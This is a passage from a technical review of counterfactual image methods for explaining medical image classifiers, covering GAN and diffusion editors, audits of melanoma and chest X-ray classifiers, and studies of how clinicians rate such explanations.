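This averages the effects of changing the stain before and after changing the tissue. Suppose the scores are −4 for the original, −3 for $x_s$, 3 for $x_m$ and 5 for the counterfactual. The stain then accounts for $(1 + 2)/2 = 1.5$ of the total rise of 9, and the tissue for the other 7.5. In the actual test, moving tiles towards high instability raised the score by a median of 8.9, with median contributions of 7.4 from tissue structure and 1.1 from stain. The software can't separate colour from structure perfectly, but this breakdown is still better evidence about the classifier than high validity.

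Žigutytė and colleagues also tested the images on three classifiers built on other encoders, and the predictions moved in the intended direction. The changes to the images are therefore unlikely to be patterns that affect only one network. However, all the classifiers were trained on slides from the same patients, so they could all rely on the same shortcut.

MoPaDi explains classifiers that take its own encoder's list $z$ as input. Such a classifier can't use anything missing from $z$, so the explanation is less likely to leave out a feature the classifier uses. But a hospital can't simply attach MoPaDi to a different classifier. Each dataset also needed its own autoencoder, trained on four or eight A100 graphics processors. The tiles show only small areas, a limit that *SCALE* tries to overcome by carrying edits across a whole slide.

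*Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (Han, Žigutytė and colleagues, 2023) used a similar design for chest X-rays. When the model added a disease to a healthy X-ray, it sometimes also drew tubes, wires or catheters. Three radiologists looked for these treatment-related features in real X-rays and found them in about 42% of 30 images with effusion and 17% of 30 with a collapsed lung. This confirms that the devices occur alongside the diseases in the data, but it doesn't show that the classifier relies on them.

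### PRISM and editing by text

In *PRISM*, Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator, on X-rays from CheXpert, using captions made from each X-ray's labels. When the user changes a caption, for example from severe pleural effusion to no finding, PRISM redraws the X-ray to match.

In a comparison of PRISM and GANterfactual at removing medical devices, the average pixel difference from the original was 0.031 for PRISM and 0.091 for GANterfactual. The classifier's output changed by 0.845 for PRISM and 0.781 for GANterfactual, but these two figures aren't comparable because each method explained a different classifier. PRISM also worked at 512 by 512 pixels and GANterfactual at 224 by 224, although Mertes and colleagues had originally run GANterfactual at 512 by 512.

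The larger problem is that PRISM doesn't use the classifier when it redraws an X-ray. Kumar and colleagues consider this a strength. They give the example of an effusion classifier that relies on a medical device. The classifier-guided image changes the decision without changing the diseased area, while PRISM changes the diseased area and leaves the devices as they were. PRISM's image is more plausible, but the classifier-guided image is more faithful because it shows that the classifier doesn't need the disease to make its decision. *PRISM*, Havaei's post for the research institute Mila, presents the method as a way to open the black box. But because the method ignores shortcuts in the data, as the post also says, it can't show that a classifier uses one.

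PRISM has learned associations of its own. When prompted to remove an enlarged heart, it also removed the pacemaker, but it kept the pacemaker when prompted to remove an effusion from the same X-ray. In another case, removing devices made the patient look more female. These examples fit Xing and colleagues' description of the control that text-prompted editors give as associative rather than causal.

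Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects in RoentMod, another text-prompted diffusion editor. Radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited X-rays realistic, but they saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images made by asking for edema, and in 35% to 50% of those made for each of the other findings. If a classifier reports an enlarged heart after RoentMod is asked to add pneumonia, it may be correct, because the edit may have enlarged the heart too.

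Text-prompted editors are still useful to a developer who already suspects a particular shortcut and can check that nothing else in the image has changed.

### Kelly and colleagues' method without a generator

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (September 2026), Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues object to both GANs and diffusion models because, when a generated image changes the decision, a reader can't tell how much of the change reflects the classifier, the generator's prior or chance in the search. Their alternative builds explanations from the classifier's responses to real images.

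A program called ReX takes images that the classifier labels as diseased, covers different parts of each one, usually with black, and records which combinations of visible parts keep the diagnosis. It repeats this with smaller and smaller parts to find a small set of pixels that is sufficient for the diagnosis by itself. A "complete" explanation must also be necessary, so that removing it from the image changes the decision. The search relies on covered images that may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data, a weakness it shares with deletion tests.

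To explain an image that the classifier labels as healthy, the method works as follows:

1. Find the most similar image among those labelled as diseased, and list the pixel values in its explanation.
2. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image, centred where the explanation was in the diseased one.
3. Move the pixels inside the rectangle towards the listed values, one step at a time, and run the classifier after each step.
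4. If the decision doesn't change, try a larger rectangle. If it does, smooth the edges and stop.

For example, if the listed values are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, a pixel at 0.3 would change to 0.6, then 0.7, then 0.9. The method copies the values without their arrangement, so it loses the texture and outline of the tumour they came from. The MRI test included FLAIR scans, where tumours look bright, so an edit may do little more than brighten a patch. That could reveal that a classifier responds only to brightness, but it would be a poor way to show that one responds to shape.

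Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 slices of brain MRI and 277 photographs of skin, all of which the classifiers had labelled negative. The comparison included GANterfactual, MoPaDi and a simple version of their own method that pastes in the whole explanation from the diseased image. An attempt succeeded if it changed the classifier's decision and the new image stayed within a set distance of the original. They measured distance with L1 (the sum of the pixel differences), L2 (the square root of the sum of their squares), SSIM, and LPIPS, which compares features that a trained network extracts from the images. The largest distance they allowed was the 99th percentile of the distances between different images in the dataset.

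With complete explanations, the new method succeeded on 85% of the MRI slices within a distance of 0.25 on LPIPS or 0.2 on SSIM (measured as 1 minus similarity). It succeeded on 67% of the skin images within 0.48 on LPIPS or 0.21 on SSIM. MoPaDi also changed decisions on MRI, but its images were much further from the originals. GANterfactual changed the decision for most MRI slices, but none of its images fell within even the largest L1 or L2 distance. On skin images, both generators and the pasting method succeeded more often than the new method once larger changes were allowed, in some cases by replacing the whole lesion.

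The GAN's images were also far more alike than the originals, which suggests that it was turning different patients' scans into nearly the same picture. MoPaDi's skin images were more alike than the originals too, but its MRI images varied more than the originals.

### How fair was the comparison?

An image outside the largest L1 distance differs more from its original than 99% of pairs of different images differ from each other. A GAN that produces such an image for every slice has failed to learn its task. Kelly and colleagues used the default settings for both generators, and their MRI data came from only 110 patients, about 88 of them for training. That gives roughly 3,100 training slices, many of them near-duplicates from the same brain, whereas Mertes and colleagues developed GANterfactual on 10,403 X-rays. The result is a realistic warning for a hospital with little data and no time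 for tuning, but it doesn't show how a well-trained GAN would perform.

Local edits also score better on the distance measures. In a hypothetical image of 256 by 256 pixels, changing a 20 by 20 patch by half of the brightness range gives an L1 distance of 200 and an L2 distance of 10. Redrawing the whole image with an error of 0.05 per pixel gives distances of about 3,277 and 12.8, even if a radiologist would notice no change. Subtracting two generated images, as Singla and colleagues do, would remove much of this error from the comparison.

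The new method also stops as soon as the classifier's decision changes, while GANterfactual is trained to push the classifier towards complete certainty. A fairer test would compare images that the classifier rates equally likely to show disease. The paper does not explain how MoPaDi, which normally works with classifiers built on its own encoder, was connected to the two classifiers in the test.

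The basic objection to generators still holds, because removing the generator removes its prior. But the experiment can't show which method explains the classifier most faithfully, since neither a small distance nor a changed decision measures faithfulness. No clinician judged the images, and Kelly and colleagues leave whether clinicians find them useful to future work.

### Explanation or adversarial example?

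A minimal edit that no clinician would recognise as disease looks a lot like an adversarial perturbation. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) points out that both are formally defined as the smallest change to the input that produces a different output. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that they differ in how strictly the new image must stay close to the original, and in their relation to the true label, because only an adversarial example has to be misclassified.

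By the true-label criterion, the method of Kelly and colleagues can produce both adversarial examples and edits that correct the classifier. If a brightened patch makes the classifier predict a tumour in a healthy brain, the prediction becomes wrong and the image is an adversarial example. The same kind of edit makes the prediction correct when the slice contains a tumour that the classifier had missed. The 560 slices included both cases, and the 85% figure doesn't separate them.

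An adversarial example can still show a developer a fault in the classifier, such as mistaking a visible grey patch for a tumour. A faint pattern that works on only one slice, and only with the classifier's exact weights, is much less informative. To tell these apart, a developer could move the patch slightly, add it to other patients' scans, and try it on a copy of the classifier, as Bender and colleagues did. If the patch still fools the classifier, the classifier has probably learned a general response to such patches.

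This kind of edit is less useful to clinicians. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) argues that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as to be close to the original, and a real brain is very unlikely to contain a smoothed grey rectangle. The edit's position also comes from another patient's scan, so it may be far from the tumour that the classifier missed. However, the method lets the user choose the location, so a radiologist could place the rectangle on a real patient's missed tumour and see how much brighter that area would have to be for the classifier to detect it.

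Another way to avoid a generator is to work with real tissue. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* introduces HIPPO, a method that removes or adds patches of tissue in a whole slide. The classifiers it examines treat a slide as a collection of separate patches, so removing one doesn't leave a black gap in the image. Tests with HIPPO showed that classifiers trained to find the spread of breast cancer may overlook small tumours, and that tissue containing no tumour can cause them to make wrong predictions. They also showed that attention maps, the usual explanation for these classifiers, often highlight regions that don't directly affect the prediction. Removing or adding a whole patch shows whether that patch affects the prediction, but not which feature inside it is responsible.

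## What have GAN-made images revealed about real medical classifiers?

Researchers trained many of the classifiers described so far only to test an explainer. In an audit, they instead take a classifier that people use, or might soon use, and try to list the features it responds to. DeGrave and colleagues, who devised the red-dot test, audited five skin-cancer classifiers. They posted the results in May 2023 and published them that December in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

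### Five melanoma classifiers

All five classifiers can separate melanoma from harmless look-alikes such as moles. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are smartphone apps for the public. ModelDerm 2018 is an academic classifier, and a later version of it received approval in Europe. DeepDerm is a reproduction of a well-known 2017 classifier, trained on the same data. SIIM-ISIC is modeled on the winner of a 2020 competition, which combined 90 networks and ran each on eight versions of every image. DeGrave and colleagues trained a version with only three networks, so their results for SIIM-ISIC may not apply to the winning classifier.

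Training a GAN explainer requires the classifier's gradient, which companies rarely provide. DeGrave and colleagues unpacked the two apps' Android installation files, extracted the networks and rebuilt them in software that can calculate gradients. On 1,000 test images, the rebuilt Scanoma's outputs correlated at 0.99 with the original's. This approach wouldn't work for a product that runs on a company's own servers. The developers of some other prominent classifiers declined to share their models.

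The auditors also measured accuracy, and none of the five classifiers did well on 282 photographs from Stanford's clinics, which include many patients with dark skin and many uncommon conditions. This was the only test set known not to overlap with any classifier's training data. Poor results on new images suggest that a classifier has learned something that doesn't apply to them, but they don't show what it has learned.

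### The correction to progressive exaggeration

DeGrave and colleagues trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. One collection has 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, and the other has 889 ordinary photographs.

They used progressive exaggeration with the correction from the red-dot test, so the discriminator no longer receives the bin of classifier probabilities. The generator minimises

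$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[D(G(x,c))\bigr] + 3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_f$$

where $x$ is the original image, $c$ is the requested bin, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_f$ are the reconstruction and classifier-consistency losses. Only $\mathcal{L}_f$ now rewards a change towards the requested bin, and it depends entirely on the classifier.

The auditors also lowered the weight on the reconstruction loss from 100 to 3, because at 100 the benign and malignant versions of a lesion looked almost the same. The lower weight made the differences visible, but the loss now discourages unneeded changes less strongly, which may partly undo the correction.

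### From pairs of images to a list of attributes

For each lesion, the generator drew one version that the classifier rated benign and another that it rated malignant. In one example, Scanoma's output was 0.82 for the original, 0.08 for the benign version and 0.94 for the malignant one. Two dermatologists then compared the two versions with each other. If a generator slightly blurs everything it draws, both versions are equally blurred, so comparing them shows no difference in sharpness. Comparing the benign version with the original would make the blur look like a reason for the benign prediction.

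Before the comparison, DeGrave and colleagues discarded image pairs that didn't fall on opposite sides of the classifier's decision threshold. Both dermatologists also checked the images for visible flaws, and either could exclude an image. A lesion stayed in the audit only if its images passed for all five classifiers, which left 100 lesions from the dermoscopic images and 92 from the photographs. This makes the classifiers easier to compare, but it favours lesions that the generators draw well, so unusual lesions are more likely to be left out.

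The 192 lesions and five classifiers gave 960 pairs of images. For each pair, the dermatologists chose the version that looked more like melanoma, then recorded what differed and in which direction. They didn't know which version the classifier had rated malignant, and the software randomized the left and right placement of the images and the order of the lesions and classifiers. Twenty pairs took about 30 minutes, so all 960 would have taken each dermatologist around 24 hours.

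For the first 100 pairs, the dermatologists described the differences in their own words. The team grouped these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs, and the dermatologists could still add to it. In the pathology study by Žigutytė and colleagues, three pathologists chose from a checklist written in advance. Such a checklist makes answers easier to compare, but it would probably have left out an attribute as unexpected as hair on the surrounding skin.

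DeGrave and colleagues scored each attribute by how often the dermatologists recorded it. If the dermatologists found more hair in the benign version in 60 of 200 assessments and more in the malignant version in 20, the scores would be 30% and 10%. An attribute was linked to one prediction only if its score for that prediction was more than twice its score for the other.

They also measured how well each dermatologist's choice of the more suspicious image matched the classifier's, using Cohen's kappa:

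$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, about one half for two images in random order. Agreement on 80% of pairs gives a kappa of 0.6, and agreement on 40% gives −0.2. Kappa was negative for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, so the dermatologists usually chose the version that ModelDerm had rated benign. Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists on both types of image, although other classifiers were more accurate.

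DeGrave and colleagues don't report how well the two dermatologists agreed, which matters because the scores average their answers. A score of 30% could mean that both noticed the attribute in 30% of pairs, or that one noticed it in 60% and the other never did.

### What the classifiers responded to

Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and both types of image, and the dermatologists recorded it in most pairs. It nearly always went with a malignant prediction, as it would for a dermatologist. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which it had never been trained on. The table lists some other differences that were among each classifier's ten most common on dermoscopic images.

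| Classifier | In the lesion | In the surrounding skin or whole image |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Atypical pigment network, patchiness | Pink tint, brown spots |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Redness, strawberry pattern | Skin grooves, hair |
| Scanoma | Atypical pigment network, number of colours | Skin grooves, pink tint |
| SSCD | Atypical pigment network, white spots | Brown spots, blurriness |
| SIIM-ISIC | Blue-white veil, white streaks | Pink tint, hair |

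Dermatologists also use several of the lesion attributes, including atypical pigment networks, multiple colours and a blue-white veil. The attributes in the last column are more doubtful. Brown spots can be a sign of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, but they aren't part of established diagnostic guidelines. The pink tint often covered the whole image, as a change in lighting would. It was most common for SIIM-ISIC, at 42% of pairs.

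Hair was usually associated with benign predictions on dermoscopic images, but with malignant predictions for some classifiers on ordinary photographs. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), the dermatologist Roxana Daneshjou, a senior author of the audit, suggests that a training set may have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain the malignant predictions, but the benign ones would require the opposite pattern in the training data.

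On ordinary photographs, the second most common difference overall was darker surrounding skin, which consistently went with malignant predictions. It was most prominent for the SIIM-ISIC classifier, which was trained only on images of light skin. The generator may not have separated skin tone, lighting and camera exposure, so the audit can't show which of these the classifiers respond to. Responding to any of them could harm patients with dark skin, because manufacturers have often designed cameras to show light skin accurately.

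The images also helped explain individual mistakes. Scanoma rated one harmless lesion malignant partly because of its dark, irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy too. It misjudged another partly because the surrounding skin had few visible grooves, a reason that is much harder to defend.

The auditors tried three saliency map methods, including Grad-CAM, and learned only that the classifier may focus on the lesion. Su-In Lee, who co-led the audit, explains in *More than skin deep* (2024), an article from her department, the University of Washington's Allen School, that skin attributes can overlap and differ in texture and tone.

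### A check without the generator

The colour shifts described earlier confirmed the finding about pink tint without using a generator. They also showed that how often dermatologists notice an attribute is a poor measure of its effect on a classifier. The dermatologists noticed a pink tint most often for SIIM-ISIC, but the tint had its largest measured effect on DeepDerm. Dermatologists may miss a subtle change that has a large effect, or notice an obvious one that contributed little.

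The auditors tested only tint in this way. The findings about hair and skin grooves depend on whether the corrected discriminator stopped the generators from making unneeded changes. Hair would be a good attribute to test next, since software can erase it from real photographs.

The list may also be incomplete. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which surgical ink on the skin raised a certified classifier's melanoma scores and reduced the share of harmless lesions it classified correctly from 84.1% to 45.8%. Ink isn't among the ten most common attributes for any of the five audited classifiers. It may not affect their scores, or too few of the 192 lesions may have had ink near them for the audit to detect an effect.

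### The earlier audit of COVID-19 classifiers

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee had already used GAN images in their audit of COVID-19 classifiers for chest X-rays. Researchers had mostly published instructions for building these classifiers rather than the trained models. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team therefore built a typical classifier and varied its design and training to produce hundreds of models to audit.

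Many of these studies used datasets in which the positive X-rays came from one source and the negative ones from another, so a classifier could succeed just by recognising the source. The models did well on held-out X-rays from the same dataset, but the Allen School (2021) reports that their accuracy fell by half on X-rays from elsewhere. Accuracy fell by a similar amount for models trained on a second dataset, which came from a single region and which the team had expected to contain fewer shortcuts.

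Besides the laterality markers mentioned earlier, the team's saliency maps sometimes highlighted the corners of the image or the diaphragm. The team also used CycleGAN to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. CycleGAN trains without the classifiers, so its changes might not affect their decisions. To check, the team ran the classifiers on the altered X-rays, and the decisions usually changed. DeGrave told Physics World that the classifiers must therefore use the features CycleGAN had changed. That slightly overstates the result, because a changed decision shows only that at least one of the changes mattered.

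The team then swapped the text markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, leaving everything else the same, and found that the models' performance depended on the markers. Together with the performance drop on outside data, this is strong evidence of a shortcut, and the evidence doesn't depend on a generator or a saliency map.

DeGrave thought these models were rarely or never used clinically. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research.

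### Why one explained image isn't enough

Joseph Janizek, who co-led the COVID-19 audit, told the Allen School that a classifier may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that problems appear only over many images. Examining many images also helps prevent false alarms. Suppose a generator randomly darkens the surrounding skin in either the benign or the malignant version of each image, and the classifier ignores this. With a single pair, the darker skin could easily be mistaken for a reason for the classifier's prediction. With six pairs, there is a 22% probability that chance alone would produce a split of more than two to one. With 40 pairs, this falls to about 4%.

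Blinding guards against a different source of error. A dermatologist who knows which version of an image the classifier rated malignant may look harder for signs of melanoma in that version and so be more likely to find them.

Neither precaution helps if the generator makes the same unneeded change every time. If it always added a red dot to the malignant version, it would score perfectly over 40 pairs, and blinded dermatologists would correctly report the dot. Showing that the classifier doesn't use a suspected feature requires testing that feature separately, for example by shifting the tint or swapping the markers.

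### Audits from 2026

Newer audits tend to use diffusion models. Cooke and colleagues used one, RoentMod, to add one disease at a time to normal chest X-rays, then ran four existing classifiers on the edited images. Adding any one of six diseases changed the predictions for the other five. Even for Ark+, the classifier least affected overall, adding a lung mass raised the other predictions by 20 to 58 percentiles. Some of these changes may be correct, since RoentMod often enlarges the heart when it adds another disease, but this is a less convincing explanation for why adding fluid to the lungs changes the prediction of a hernia.

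Cooke and colleagues then trained a model on both real and edited X-rays. It relied less on these shortcuts and did better on outside data for five of the six diseases. But because every edit added only one disease, the model tended to underestimate one disease when another was present.

Rahman and colleagues tested whether an audit gives the right answer. Their diffusion model changes seven features that dermatologists score in suspected melanomas. They ran it on control classifiers they had trained to detect just one of these features.

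The first attempt failed. A control meant to detect blue-white veils responded about four times as strongly to blood vessels as to veils. Veils were so rare that the control's two groups of training images differed more in blood vessels than in veils, so it had probably learned to detect vessels. The audit's result may therefore have been correct, even though it didn't match the intended feature. Rahman and colleagues then built new controls from pairs of images that matched on the other six features, and the audit found the intended feature in all 16.

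They also audited 15 melanoma classifiers that they had trained on one public collection. Increasing the pigmentation raised the score in all 15. Before the score was converted to a probability, the average increase was 3.12, enough to raise a probability of 0.10 to about 0.72. The edit also changed other features, including the veil, but in a follow-up analysis of six of the classifiers, the veil accounted for no more than 18% of the effect. This supports the earlier finding that melanoma classifiers use pigmentation.

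However, Rahman and colleagues trained another 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, from which a classifier can't learn what melanoma looks like. Eleven of these also responded most to pigmentation, although only about a quarter as strongly as the classifiers trained on real labels. Pigmentation may therefore rank first simply because it varies so much between skin images. It also ranked first for all five classifiers in DeGrave and colleagues' GAN audit, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the audit had no classifiers trained on shuffled labels for comparison.

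## How do clinicians rate these explanations?

The dermatologists in these audits described what had changed in an image. In other studies, participants judged whether an explanation helped them understand the classifier, or whether the redrawn images looked real. They mostly favoured counterfactual images, but it is often unclear whether a high rating reflects an accurate explanation or just a convincing one.

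### The residents' study

Singla and colleagues asked 12 radiology residents (doctors training to be radiologists) to judge explanations of a classifier's predictions about whether a heart was enlarged. The study used six chest X-rays: two that the classifier rated clearly positive, two clearly negative and two in between. For each X-ray, the residents first gave their own diagnosis, then saw the classifier's decision and said whether they agreed with it.

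They then rated the decision by scoring their agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They did this under four conditions: no explanation, a saliency map, a video that alternated between CycleGAN's negative and positive images, and a video of the graded series from progressive exaggeration. The table shows the average ratings. The last three statements applied only to the videos.

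| Statement | No explanation | Saliency map | CycleGAN | Progressive exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understand how the AI made this assessment | 3.14 | 3.31 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| The changes are related to an enlarged heart | – | – | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| The images look like a chest X-ray | – | – | 4.55 | 4.24 |
| The images look like this patient's X-ray | – | – | 4.51 | 4.14 |

Of the six possible comparisons between conditions in the first row, only progressive exaggeration against no explanation was statistically significant (p = 0.018). Progressive exaggeration scored 0.41 points higher than saliency maps, but given how much the answers varied, the gap had to be about 0.5 points to be significant. The study therefore doesn't show that residents understood the classifier better with counterfactual images than with saliency maps, but 12 people are too few to rule out a real difference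 of this size.

The order of the conditions may have inflated the one significant result. The condition without an explanation always came first, and the other three followed in random order. The residents had therefore already answered the same question about the same X-ray before they saw any explanation, and being asked again after seeing something new may encourage a higher rating. But saliency maps and CycleGAN videos also came later, and they scored only 0.17 and 0.10 points higher than no explanation. Unless those two confused the residents, the order probably accounts for only a small part of the 0.58-point gain from progressive exaggeration.

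The analysis also treats the 72 responses for each condition as independent, although each of the 12 residents gave six of them. If a resident who prefers one explanation for the first X-ray tends to prefer it for the rest, the later responses add little information. When the preferences of one resident for different X-rays have a correlation of $\rho$, the 72 responses are worth about

$$\frac{72}{1 + 5\rho}$$

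independent ones. That is 21 if $\rho$ is 0.5, and 12 if $\rho$ is 1. On the other hand, the analysis ignores the fact that the same residents rated all four conditions. Taking this into account would remove differences in how generous each resident is, which would make the comparison more precise. The true p-value could therefore be higher or lower than 0.018.

The comparison with saliency maps may also have been uneven. One survey question is about a heatmap's highlighted regions, which suggests that the residents saw a heatmap alongside the progressive exaggeration video. If so, they compared a saliency map alone with a video and a heatmap together.

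### Is it 57% or 24%?

After each X-ray, the residents chose the explanation that helped them most. According to the paper's text, they chose progressive exaggeration in 57% of responses, but a table gives its average as 0.24, or 24%. This discrepancy appears in both the published article and the accepted manuscript.

The other numbers strongly suggest that 57% is correct. The table gives 0.05 for no explanation, 0.18 for saliency maps and 0.16 for CycleGAN. With 0.57, the total is 0.96, which accounts for nearly all the responses, but with 0.24 it is only 0.63. The average of 0.05, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.57 is exactly 0.24, so the table probably shows that average by mistake. The reported test statistic of 21.5 is also much closer to what an average of 0.57 would give (about 25) than to what 0.24 would give (about 3.5).

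The residents clearly preferred progressive exaggeration, choosing it in 57% of responses and saliency maps in 18%. But 57% is about 41 responses, which could have come from as few as seven residents.

### Understanding or agreement?

The residents' written reasons for their ratings raise doubts about what "I understand" measures. The average rating was above the midpoint of the scale even when residents were given no explanation. In 23 responses, residents either said they understood the decision because it was correct, or assumed that the classifier compared the width of the heart with that of the chest, as they did, though they had seen nothing to support this. A video of a widening heart would probably strengthen that assumption, even if the classifier relied on something else.

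Singla and colleagues use the second statement in the table to measure how well an explanation justifies the classifier's decision. But residents can only compare the changes with what they know about enlarged hearts, so their answers measure plausibility. If a classifier relied on the film's exposure, the most faithful video would show the image getting darker or lighter, and a careful resident would give it the lowest rating because exposure has nothing to do with an enlarged heart.

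Residents reported such changes, in density, contrast or other attributes unrelated to the diagnosis, in 17 responses about progressive exaggeration. These could be shortcuts, but residents also mentioned them in 17 responses about CycleGAN, which trains without the classifier's gradient. The changes may therefore reflect general differences between X-rays with high and low scores, whether or not the classifier uses those differences.

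CycleGAN got high ratings for realism because its videos seemed to change the X-ray so little. In 23 responses, residents said they couldn't see any change. An unchanged X-ray looks real and clearly belongs to the same patient, but it doesn't explain the prediction.

### The GANterfactual study

Mertes and colleagues ran a larger study, with 118 people recruited online. Only eight had any experience in health care, so the results are a better guide to how patients might respond than to how clinicians might. The study's advantage is that it tested participants' understanding instead of only asking them whether they understood.

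Each participant saw only one type of explanation, either GANterfactual's counterfactual images, LIME heatmaps or LRP heatmaps. They looked at 12 chest X-rays, chosen so that the classifier was right about six and wrong about six. For each X-ray, they moved a slider to blend it into its counterfactual image or to add a heatmap. They said whether they would diagnose pneumonia and predicted the classifier's decision, then learned what it had actually decided.

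The counterfactual group predicted the classifier's decisions far better than the other two. Mertes and colleagues report a Cohen's $d$ (the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group) of 1.47 compared with LRP and 1.55 compared with LIME. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the counterfactual group did better than about 93% of people in either of the other groups. Effects this large are rare in studies of explanations and too large to attribute to chance.

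The counterfactual group was also more satisfied with the explanations ($d$ = 0.70 and 0.64). It trusted the classifier more than the LRP group did, but the difference from the LIME group was not significant. Mertes and colleagues say that the LIME group's trust was similar and may have been unjustified, since that group predicted so poorly. However, the statistics reported for trust in the counterfactual and LIME groups are inconsistent, because a $t$-value of −0.29 would give a p-value well above the reported 0.07. If the p-value is correct, trust may have differed between these two groups as well.

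It is also unclear whether more trust was a good thing. The classifier was usually right on the test images, but it was right on only half of those the participants saw. They knew what the classifier had decided but not whether it was correct, so they had little basis for deciding how much to trust it.

### Did the direction of change give the answer away?

The prediction task has a flaw that favours counterfactual images. GANterfactual is built to reverse the classifier's decision, so if the lungs become clearer as the slider moves, the classifier must have predicted pneumonia for the original, and if they become cloudier, it must have predicted healthy lungs. If every counterfactual image did change the decision, someone who noticed this could get all 12 predictions right without knowing what in the original X-ray had led to the classifier's decision. The feedback after each prediction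 made the rule easy to learn.

The heatmaps offered no such clue. Mertes and colleagues point out that clear and cloudy lungs differ in the same places, so a heatmap highlights similar regions whichever decision the classifier made. They had also removed the negative values from the LIME and LRP maps because these confused people in a pilot study. Medical knowledge would not have helped much either. A perfect radiologist who assumed the classifier was always right would have scored six out of 12, the expected score from tossing a coin, and missed the bonus for getting at least two-thirds right.

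The paper doesn't report whether participants used this rule, so the size of its effect is unknown. But the rule would work even with a misleading explanation. Suppose the classifier ignored red dots, but the generator added one whenever it redrew an X-ray as diseased and removed one whenever it redrew an X-ray as healthy. Participants would soon learn that a disappearing dot meant the classifier had predicted pneumonia, and they would predict its decisions perfectly while being wrong about how it made them.

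To find out, researchers could add a group that sees the word "clearer" or "cloudier" in place of the generator's images. If this group did as well as the counterfactual group, the images would have contributed nothing beyond the direction of change. Researchers could also let people study the explanations first, then ask them to predict the classifier's decisions on new X-rays without any explanation. This would test whether they had learned something general about the classifier.

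Participants also described in their own words what they thought the classifier used, a task where the direction of change would not directly give the answer. The counterfactual group did better again ($d$ = 0.85 compared with LRP and 0.66 compared with LIME). The researchers gave full marks for mentioning cloudiness or clarity of the lungs because the classifier was trained on images labelled by lung opacity, but a classifier can predict that label from other features.

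Some people in the LIME and LRP groups wrote that the classifier used the abdomen, the spine or the armpits, and received no marks for these answers. If the classifier did use shortcuts in those areas, the answers were correct and should have received marks. The researchers could have checked this by covering the areas outside the lungs and running the classifier again.

### Ophthalmologists and redrawn retinas

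Newer studies use diffusion models. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (2025), Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues redrew photographs of the retina to add or remove signs of diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. They tested the images on ophthalmologists in two ways.

The first test measured realism. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw three photographs at a time for up to 20 seconds and tried to pick out the generated one. They succeeded 36.3% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. With an older method that changes the image without a generative model, ophthalmologists succeeded 90.4% of the time.

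The second test was whether the changes made medical sense. Five ophthalmologists graded 20 real photographs and 20 redrawn ones as healthy or as diseased enough to refer to a specialist. They gave the intended answer for 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the redrawn ones. The difference was not significant, but 200 gradings leave a lot of uncertainty, and the reported confidence interval for the redrawn images runs from about 64% to 88%.

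The choice of images also favoured the method, because Ilanchezian and colleagues used only redrawn photographs in the second test that more than five people had mistaken for real in the first. Some of the raters had also co-written the paper. The photographs were only 224 by 224 pixels, which may have hidden small flaws.

The same approach worked less well on OCT scans. Ophthalmologists picked out the generated scan more often than chance for every diagnosis, and 66.7% of the time when the model had redrawn a diseased retina as healthy. After the test, raters said some of the changes looked too regular. The model also tended to fill in cavities caused by fluid without returning the swollen retina to its normal thickness. GANterfactual had similar difficulty removing pneumonia.

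### Can clinicians tell GAN images from real ones?

Researchers have also tested GAN images that were not made to explain a classifier. In *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography*, Myong, Yoon and colleagues (2023) showed five radiologists 55 GAN-made and 48 real chest X-rays. The radiologists correctly labelled 66.2% of them as real or fake, with individual scores between 57% and 78%. They recognised about 58% of the GAN images as fake.

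The radiologists then diagnosed a set of real X-rays and a set of GAN-made ones, and did better on the GAN images.

| | Real X-rays | GAN X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 48.3% | 83.5% |
| Effusion | 61.3% | 80.8% |
| Lung mass | 38.5% | 25.3% |
| No findings | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| Average | 58.6% | 73.7% |

Myong and colleagues suggest that the GAN exaggerated large signs because distinct features help an image pass the discriminator. Only the differences for enlarged heart and effusion were significant. Labeling errors may also have contributed. Software had assigned many of the labels on the real X-rays, and a radiologist who disagreed with a wrong label would have been marked incorrect. If GANs exaggerate signs, a doctor may find a counterfactual image convincing because it shows a textbook case, even though the classifier responds to much fainter signs.

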